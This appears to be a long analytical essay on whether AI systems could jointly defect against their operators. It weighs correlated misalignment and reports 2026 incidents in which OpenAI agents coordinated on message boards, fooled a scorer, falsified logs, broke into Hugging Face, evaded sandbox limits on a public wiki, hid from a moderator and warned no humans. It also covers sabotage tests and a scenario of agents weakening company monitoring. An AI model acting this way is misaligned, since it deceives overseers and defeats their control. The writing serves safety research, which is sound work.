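During the first days, people might not know which of these was happening. A joint defection might look like an ordinary conflict, since many people might side with the AI systems. Christiano's test is whether powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards. If they do, and people probably can't get rid of them, it wasn't just an accident. If engineers can restart the systems and they go back to work as instructed, it probably was an accident.

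The test separates accidents from takeovers, but it can't tell a single winner from a joint defection. For that, we would have to see how many defecting systems were left and how they treated each other. A single winner would leave one system, or one set of copies acting together, while a successful joint defection would leave several, perhaps already fighting over what they had gained. The test can also miss a takeover attempt, because a misaligned system whose attempt was failing might return to work and behave perfectly until the next crisis. Engineers would have to check whether the systems had hidden anything or resisted repair, as well as whether they were working again.

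Applying the test after a successful takeover would be too late to be useful, but the views also predict different warning signs. They differ most on how many failed attacks to expect. If misaligned systems are rivals in a hurry, there should be many, including some large ones. A joint defection could follow a period with few or no attacks, although Christiano expected clear experimental evidence in advance. A lack of attacks outside the laboratory is therefore evidence against the rivalry view, but it is little evidence either way about joint defection.

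| View | What we should see before a catastrophe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint defection | Laboratory demonstrations of systems that misbehave only when they expect to succeed; small incidents, then possibly a quiet period | AI systems reliably expose each other's misconduct, even when joining in would pay |
| Rivalry | Many failed attacks, sabotage of newer versions, and AI systems informing on each other | Systems with different goals cooperate in misconduct and keep it secret |
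| Single winner | One developer's lead grows as progress speeds up, and its best systems stay inside the company | Several developers stay close together, or quickly copy each advance |
| Plain accident | Outages that spread further as dependence grows, from faults that bring the systems no advantage | Systems conceal the faults or resist repair |

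## Would many AI systems go wrong for the same reason?

Even AI systems that would never make a deal with each other could defect in the same week if one flaw had made them all misaligned. Suppose a country relies on 20 key AI systems, and each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. On average, two of them will be. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least ten are misaligned is about 7 in a million. If a single cause makes either all 20 misaligned or none of them, the average is still two, but the probability that at least ten are misaligned is 10%.

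A shared cause can make many systems much more likely to go wrong together, even if it accounts for only a small part of each system's risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw that makes all 20 systems go wrong, and that independent flaws bring each system's total risk up to 10%. The probability that ten or more systems go wrong is then about 1%, roughly 1,400 times as high as it would be if each system's 10% risk were fully independent.

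| Misaligned systems needed | All flaws independent | 1% chance of a shared flaw, the rest independent | One cause decides for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 20 | 88% | 85% | 10% |
| At least 4 of 20 | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| At least 6 of 20 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 10% |
| At least 10 of 20 | 0.0007% | 1.0% | 10% |

A common cause is most dangerous when a defection needs many systems. If any four systems could defeat the people in charge, independent flaws would be slightly more dangerous than a common cause, and if any one system could, they would be far more dangerous. All these figures are chances of misalignment. The chance of a joint defection would be lower, because the misaligned systems would also have to hide their misalignment and then act.

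### What AI systems have in common

Systems from different companies may share a base model or have learned from much of the same text by similar methods. Developers also train new models on the output of older ones, which could carry a flaw from one product to another.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve researchers, models a fleet of AI agents that share a base model. Adding agents averages out their independent mistakes, much as a bank reduces its risk by lending to many borrowers. But the shared base model leaves a minimum level of risk that adding agents doesn't reduce. Separating the agents slows the spread of a failure but doesn't lower that minimum either. The numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe calibrating their risk model to real deployment and market data as the central open problem. Without those data,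 we can't tell how much AI-run power depends on the same few base models.

The number of AI products probably overstates how much the underlying systems differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Google model, text-unicorn, with palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer. When both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A customer who used one model to check the other would have had almost no independent check.

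AI systems could also go wrong for the same reason because of something in their shared environment. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that many agents work in the same code repository or visit the same websites. Something they all read there could make them misaligned during that work, even if they had no lasting bad goal that a test could have found beforehand. Anderson leaves open how far such a failure would carry over from one company's models to another's.

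### Agents that make the same choice

Copies of one model can make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers started 30 agents at the same moment and asked them to build a computer game together. Eighteen of them gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

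This similarity caused problems when the agents shared something scarce. In one experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million, of which the system accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on the same strategy and all cheated at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

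Agents can also end up alike by copying each other. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave groups of up to 1,000 agents a choice between two meaningless options. Each agent started with a random option. The researchers then picked one agent at a time, showed it what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. Each agent had ten turns on average.

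One formula described nine of the ten models they compared. If m is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, the chance that an agent picks the first is:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

β measures how strongly the majority attracts an agent. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random. When β is 3.75, a value that matched GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour, an agent facing a 60–40 split has an 82% chance of siding with the majority. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, the attraction weakened as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They ran GPT-4 Turbo only once with 1,000 agents, and inferred from β that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could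 agree in groups at least that large.

These agents could see each other's choices, so the experiment measured conformity rather than a common cause. The stakes were also minimal. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) notes that the agents had no memory, no reward and no correct answer to find. But *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the same peer pressure can lead agents to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values.

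An experiment by NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, comes closer to testing for a common cause. Agents met in random pairs, each picked a word from a list, and both earned a reward if the words matched. They saw only their own recent rounds and didn't know they belonged to a group. Once a group was large enough, it was practically certain to settle on one particular word. The size needed ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Two large groups of the same model would therefore probably settle on the same word without any contact. Sometimes a group settled on a word that agents disfavoured when choosing alone, so tests of single agents would have predicted the wrong result.

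### Models from different companies make similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues also measured how often different models make the same errors. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had each answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that models may become less varied as they improve.

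Some of this agreement may come from the questions. An accurate model gets few easy questions wrong, so many of its errors may be on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, which careful people might also get wrong.

Shared errors are more worrying when one AI system monitors another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. A monitoring system could likewise miss a fault it shares with the system it monitors. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* advises overseers to treat unanimous agreement among AI systems in a new or ambiguous situation as a possible warning sign.

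Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of the applicants for a job. If the employers had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of them would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared error doesn't explain the whole difference.

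Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from earlier research and because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction.

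### Traits that pass through training data

A developer that trains one model on another's output might pass on more than it intends. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a 2025 experiment in which researchers told a model to love cats, asked it to continue lists of random numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers alone. The second model then tended to name cats as its favourite animal. If a hidden goal could spread in the same way, filtering the data for suspicious words wouldn't stop it.

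Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged, but disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, the original model named wolves in about 9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves, it named them in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with an empty one.

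These results make it less likely that a hidden goal would spread by accident through the industry's data. They don't rule it out, because the original experiment also worked reliably on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its customer training service works.

Visibly flawed training data may be a more serious common cause. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in many unrelated areas. If several companies bought the same flawed dataset, it could harm all their models at once.

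### Safety techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai mainly asked whether different safety techniques would fail under the same conditions. If a developer relies on ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them. The cheapest techniques had nearly all their weaknesses in common. The standard one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds of answers they rate highly. Another replaces the human raters with an AI system, and a third has a weaker supervisor train a more capable model. All three could fail if:

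- AI abilities grew extremely large or jumped suddenly
- models learned early in training to pretend to be aligned
- narrow training produced broad misconduct, as in the insecure code experiments
- judging an answer was about as hard as producing it
- good behaviour in training didn't carry over to new situations

Some other techniques have different weaknesses. Dung and Mai thought that debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, could expose a model that was pretending to be aligned, but the debaters might collude. Adjusting a model's internal representations avoids collusion but could fail if the model starts pretending early in training. Both techniques depend on good behaviour carrying over to new situations. So does every other technique Dung and Mai examined except Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. They expected it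 to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have little reason to switch to it.

Dung and Mai based the comparison on their own judgement, not on experiments, and they call it highly exploratory. A shared weakness also makes failure more likely but not certain, so two developers could use the same technique under the same bad conditions and get different results. But human feedback is now a default part of training, so a condition that made it fail would threaten most of the industry at once.

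### From shared mistakes to shared disloyalty

None of these studies tested whether AI systems turn against their operators for the same reason. Two models that learned the same false claim from the same websites might still behave very differently if each controlled a fuel depot.

Models seem to differ more in their conduct than in their mistakes. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, describe Emergence World, a simulation in which ten agents share a town where they can work, vote, steal and burn down buildings. Its creators ran separate towns on models from four companies, all from the same starting point. All ten Grok agents died within four days. All ten Gemini agents survived 15 days despite extreme violence, while the GPT-5-mini agents all died with little violence. However, luck may explain some of the contrast, because each model had only one town,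 and Hyland-Wood and colleagues found large differences between runs with identical rules in their own version of the simulation.

A sabotage test described on Anthropic's alignment blog came closer to showing disloyalty. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced part of a training experiment with zeros, let the run appear successful and admitted the change only when asked directly. Several other models also interfered without permission, but they disclosed what they had done. Systems that disclose their misconduct would be poor partners in a joint defection.

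Even copies of one model may work against each other. In another of its multi-agent experiments, Anthropic told three copies to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without mentioning the other two. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and this shared assumption led them to lock each other out and attack each other with self-replicating malware. A common cause would lead to joint defection only if it also left the systems with goals they could pursue side by side, such as a high score for each on its own task.

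A study could measure this by training many small models in pairs that share a base model, a dataset, a training method or none of these. Researchers would then test each model alone, in situations where misconduct seemed likely to succeed, and count how often the partner of a misaligned model was also misaligned. If 10% of all models were misaligned, a rate of 10% among those partners would suggest that models become misaligned independently, while a rate of 100% would suggest a single cause. Even a rate of 40% would be serious, because under the beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe correlated events, it would give about a 6% chance that at least ten of the 20 key systems were misaligned. The researchers would also have to include some models with known hidden goals to check that their tests could detect such goals. The results might not carry over to much larger models.

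A common cause can also make many systems reliably good. If each of 20 systems has a 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance that none is misaligned is 90% if a common cause determines the outcome for all of them, compared with 12% if they are independent. Developers could learn about thousands of copies by testing a few, and correct them all with one update. An Anthropic study found that teams of AI agents generally behaved less ethically than single agents. The gap was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, a model the company had tested specifically for safety in this kind of work.

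The translation experiment had a similar result. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of each model's 120 runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In many of the truces across all the models, agents removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned the task their users had given them. The same ability to settle differences could help misaligned copies defect together.

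## Do AI agents join one another's misconduct? The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of copies of one OpenAI model cooperated in misconduct during a cybersecurity test, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They found a way to communicate, worked together on ways to cheat, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was a joint defection because the agents acted against their operator to win a reward, but it was small and had a very limited aim.

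Most of what we know about why the agents joined comes from Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning, and published their findings on 26 August.

### From one request for help to 700 attackers

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, which they hadn't intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

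On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

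Agents had already been leaving each other messages for two months. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent in a training run on 12 May that left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began leaving their own. OpenAI wiped this message board in early July when it rebuilt the system that held it, without understanding the board's significance. But the research model had been in training while the board existed, so the agents of 8 July may already have learned that looking for each other was useful.

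Similar beginnings led to very different outcomes, as in threshold models of riots. Agents had started another board about five hours before the successful one, but it never became nearly as popular, and the investigators don't say why. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox and announced it, but no agent ever wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently on its own, and others copied it. At least three agents seem to have worked out how to falsify records of their own actions before the agent whose method spread. One of the three stopped running within half a minute, and the other two apparently never posted instructions that others could use.

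The board's early projects had little to do with Hugging Face. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they had also concluded from a paper about the test that an automated scorer would check how they had found the answer, so they began trying to fool the scorer. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and early the next morning it took confidential data from the company's servers. After another agent repeated this and posted the result, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. In total, about 700 agents took part.

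This apparent cascade has two possible explanations. Agents may have joined because others had joined, or because they had all just learned that the attack worked. In the second case, the news could have prompted each agent separately, without one defection causing the next. The agents' reasoning contains some evidence for both explanations. One agent that knew it was exceeding its task continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

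OpenAI's scorer never checked how agents had found their answers, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. OpenAI found that the work they did because they feared such a check did not raise their scores. The false belief that the check existed had spread through the group along with the methods, and hundreds of agents acted on it for days.

### Who gave the orders and who took the risks

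About ten hours after the board began, its founder met an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder gave this successor its notes, and the successor began organizing the other agents. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra estimate that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of their work, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the successor. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, including the first to run its own commands on the company's servers.

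The agents developed rules for pausing, stopping and vetoing each other's plans, and often obeyed them. When a coordinator asked the others to wait while it prepared to copy data, some decided that they needed its permission to continue. But the rules sometimes failed, as when one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan and then went ahead. Anyone could post under any name, and agents did not start using a reliable way to prove who had written a message until 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. By then they had cooperated for more than four days with almost no way to check who they were dealing with. The rival systems in AI Futures Project's scenario, by contrast, needed special chips to enforce their deal.

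Some of the group's experiments could ruin the run of the agent that tried them. The successor told certain agents to act as recruiters, and they looked for agents that had little budget left. They also looked for "poisoned" agents, which had already seen a forbidden answer and expected the scorer to disqualify them. One agent got permission to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer told this agent that it had nothing to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others, and the agent seems to have run the experiment. In an earlier test, a volunteer announced its plan and never posted again. Within ten minutes, the others had concluded that the loss was permanent and were warning each other not to repeat the test.

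Altruism explains only part of this, because many of the volunteers thought they had little left to lose. One volunteer that still had a very large budget eventually reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Minutes before submitting its answer, the agent that had first proposed one kind of risky experiment called off its own trial because it judged the risk to its score too great. In the coup model's terms, recruiters were looking for agents that would lose almost nothing if the attempt failed.

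Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think an unidentified outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The group had not broken up because agents quarrelled or informed on one another, and OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Other agents were meanwhile breaking into OpenAI's research systems. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it found that its own agents were responsible.

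### Why agents joined, and why none is known to have warned anyone

The investigators had AI systems label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
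| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, three quarters of the agents joined without an order. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, count the 66 that wanted infrastructure or credentials as seeking power. That is a strong interpretation of the label, since an agent may want a password only to learn how a scorer works. Still, OpenAI found that some agents had stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and were collecting access and information for the group.

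The agents also did little free-riding, or leaving the work to others while sharing in the result. Free-riding often hinders human revolts, because people who stay at home also benefit if the revolution succeeds. On the message board, agents usually shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Since only 21 of the 100 gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack, many may have contributed out of habit or because it took almost no effort.

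Many agents recognized that they were doing something wrong. In a sample of between 10 and 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often described the attack as outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, citing "huge ethical risks", but kept using the stolen credentials. A third asked the group whether it could email a real researcher to request access to data, and dropped the idea when a peer vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The agents objected to some actions and sometimes stopped each other from taking them, but their objections rarely kept any of them out of the attack.

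The number of refusals is uncertain. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. Leech and Fraser write that about 50 agents declined, which is roughly the number that did not join. But an agent that did not join might have been busy with something else or about to run out of budget, and the investigators describe only one complete refusal.

None of the agents is known to have warned a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered it. Some agents thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. One agent considered keeping a method to itself in case others used it and people then blocked the method, which may mean it was worried about informers.

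AI agents sometimes report one another's cheating. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical problems and told them not to cheat. After about an hour, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The method spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Sixty-two agents never noticed the cheating. Of the other 38, 14 cheated and 24 refused and raised the alarm, for example by reporting the fault to the organizers or calling a boycott. They failed to stop the cheating because nobody was reading their reports at the time.

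The DeepMind agents had a channel for complaints, which the OpenAI agents lacked. They also had a motive to complain, because every problem a cheating agent claimed left one fewer for honest agents to solve. At OpenAI, one agent's cheating took nothing away from the others. The two groups also ran different models, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. It does suggest that developers could get more warnings if they gave agents an obvious place to send them and made sure someone read them.

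### Limits of the investigation and disputed figures

OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation and could remove confidential details from the published version. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They did not study how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not run the main model themselves. Their data covered a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the entries. All the forgeries the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but convincing ones would have been harder to notice.

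The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. These problems cast the most doubt on the counts of the agents' motives. The evidence that the board existed and the attack happened is much stronger, because Hugging Face detected the break-in independently and OpenAI accepts that its agents were responsible.

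Some published figures disagree. Leech and Fraser count 1,196 agents on the board and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* counts 1,206, a trivial difference. Leech and Fraser also say that 533 agents joined the attack, but in the investigators' report 533 is the size of the group in which 90% joined, and the total is about 700. The disagreement about motive is more important. OpenAI calls the search for solutions a primary driver of the incident, while Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra think that learning about the scorer mattered more. In the sample of 100, about 60 agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators found the two motives hard to separate.

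### A second group of agents, on a German wiki

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which describes about 18,000 posts they had found on DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki that anyone can edit. The posters identified themselves as OpenAI agents and seemed to be working on timed tasks that involved looking things up online. OpenAI had tried to limit them to reading websites, but they got round this restriction and used the wiki to ask for answers, pool their results and tell each other how to evade other restrictions.

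Willison (2026) gives a timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The first test edits date from 11 May, and agents began posting links on DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator cleaned up some of this activity on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. The researchers, quoted by Clark, write that the drop came a day after OpenAI found out and that OpenAI had probably intervened.

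Fortune (2026) reports that researchers think these agents were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face, because they had permission to use the web and did not need to escape from isolation. Willison asked how so many agents had found the same obscure wiki, and suggested that training might have taught the model where to look. If so, their shared training led them there, and they did not need to invite one another.

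The size of the group is unclear because sources count names, and an agent could use more than one. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 names that agents gave themselves, while TechSpot reports 14,666 edits under 3,103 names in the published data. Accounts also differ on when OpenAI's leadership knew. The sudden stop suggests that somebody at the company acted in June, but Reuters, as Willison quotes it, reported in September that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and had not disclosed it.

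### How well the incidents support joint defection

The two incidents partly answer sceptics who had asked why AI systems would ever form a coalition. Agents with separate tasks found each other and recruited others without human encouragement. They shared work freely, and no agent in the July group is known to have exposed the rest. All this happened without enforceable agreements. Of the five conditions for joint defection, the incidents most strongly support the last, that one defection makes others more likely.

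But cooperation was unusually easy for these agents. Nearly all those in the July attack were copies of one model from one developer. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes the unauthorized messaging grew out of that training. The agents also wanted the same thing, and one agent could learn how the scorer worked without preventing the others from learning it too. In Anthropic's translation experiment, copies of one model attacked each other when they believed they were in each other's way. The AI systems of two hostile states might have no training in common and might want things that only one side could have. The investigators mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so the behavior may not be limited to OpenAI's models, but neither of these incidents shows agents from rival companies cooperating.

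The agents did not try to gain lasting power in the week that the investigators studied. They were trying to pass a test, and they gathered most of their access for that purpose. The evidence from before and after that week is thinner. In late June, according to OpenAI, an agent used stolen administrator rights to create an account that would remain in the system. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters, which the outside investigators did not examine. The board also let the group keep information after individual agents' runs ended. Agents passed on their notes before they finished, and a later wave rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted some of its customs.

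Leech and Fraser think the incident fits the hypothesis that severe misalignment depends on context, and that grading and impossible tasks bring it out. If so, an agent that behaves this way in a test might be harmless in a job where no one grades it. That would be reassuring about ordinary use, but less reassuring about an emergency in which people pressed AI systems to do impossible tasks.

The incidents provide the least evidence about whether misaligned systems would behave well until defection could succeed. These agents started cheating as soon as they got stuck, wrote openly about it in their reasoning, and rarely seemed concerned about human observers. A system waiting for a chance to succeed would have behaved quite differently and left much less for investigators to find.

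### Were they warning shots?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a warning shot, a failure that reveals a danger while people can still act on it. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, went further and said that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes severity, not the probability or timing of a takeover. Its starting point is the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers.

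Cotra thought that another equally large jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and expected them to be capable of this within about six months. They might then weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and eventually control its AI development while governments and armies came to depend on its systems. This scenario involves a single company and doesn't need a war. Its later stages require things that the July agents did not show, above all a goal that outlasts the test and a sustained effort to deceive people. The estimate is best taken as the judgement of someone who had studied the evidence closely and found it much worse than expected.

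Christiano's predictions from 2023 have held up fairly well. The attack on Hugging Face was strange behaviour outside the laboratory, as Christiano had expected, and it fell well short of AI systems taking over a country. It was also a medium-sized warning, which Christiano had feared might never come if people stopped the small failures early. OpenAI did not stop them, although one of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack began, staff traced a security tool's alarm to agents using a message board and advised that the test did not have to stop.

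After the small warnings, OpenAI fixed particular faults and resumed its tests, the kind of weak response that Christiano had predicted. It did more after the July attack, when it locked away the research model, delayed training runs and changed parts of its training. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that the company slowed its most advanced development, and that more than 100 companies signed an open letter. That is a stronger response than Christiano expected, although the letter was about AI-powered cyberattacks and the companies went on building more capable agents.

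Cotra feared that there might not be another warning as clear as this one, because future agents could hide their tracks better and companies could play down what they found. The wiki incident partly supports this concern, since the public learned of it only when outsiders published their findings. It also shows that a company can't always keep such an incident secret. The agents had left thousands of posts on a public website, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites where agents had gathered.

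## Does a crisis between states make defection more likely?

No war prompted the attack on Hugging Face, so AI systems can defect together without a crisis between states. A crisis could still make defection more tempting or more likely to succeed. In the worked coup model, the systems defected only when a crisis both made the punishment for failure lighter and reduced the number of systems that had to take part. Whether a real crisis would do both depends largely on how much governments rely on AI when the crisis begins and whom they blame when something goes wrong.

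### What armed forces already leave to AI

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and other data for commanders and greatly speeds up the US military's targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, but many people worked at once, so we can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent checking each target.

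The war also brought more AI into military transport. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes technical experts who worked beside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, and built dozens of prototype apps. But Stanley admitted in September that the Pentagon was still bad at connecting its logistics data with procurement and the supply chain. An AI system that runs a whole military's fuel supply, like the one in the blockade scenario, therefore probably won't exist soon.

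The Pentagon is trying to go further. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one new tool built on AI agents. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a December memo set near-term deadlines for the command two months after Pete Hegseth proposed it.

Maven mainly gives people information and options. A misaligned version could leave a target off the list or invent one, but it could not keep control of a base after officers had stopped trusting it. Joint defection requires much more power than that. We can also learn little from military use about power grids and telephone networks, which AI systems also run in the blockade scenario.

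Governments' clearest promises of human control concern nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use them, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a British promise from 2022 to maintain "human political control" however Britain uses AI in its strategic systems, and a Chinese white paper from November 2025 that calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems".

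These promises lack detail. The US and Chinese leaders jointly affirmed human control of nuclear use in November 2024 but did not define how that control should work. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes that, at a minimum, leaders should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* reports that there are still no agreed definitions or ways to hold states to their promises.

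In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

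A government could fully keep such a promise and still lose control of events, as in the version of Critch's Flash War where people start the war because of a false report.

### Distraction and haste

The simplest reason to expect a crisis to help a misaligned system is that officials who are watching a border have less time to read logs. Crises also make people more alert, but whether that helps them detect the system depends on what threat they fear. Officials worried about enemy hackers will search the same networks and records in which the system's activity might show up, while those worried about an invasion may look only at satellite pictures.

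Distraction during a crisis also matters less if people were paying little attention to supervising AI systems beforehand. In June 2026, when no war was distracting them, OpenAI staff found agents using a message board and saw no need to stop the test.

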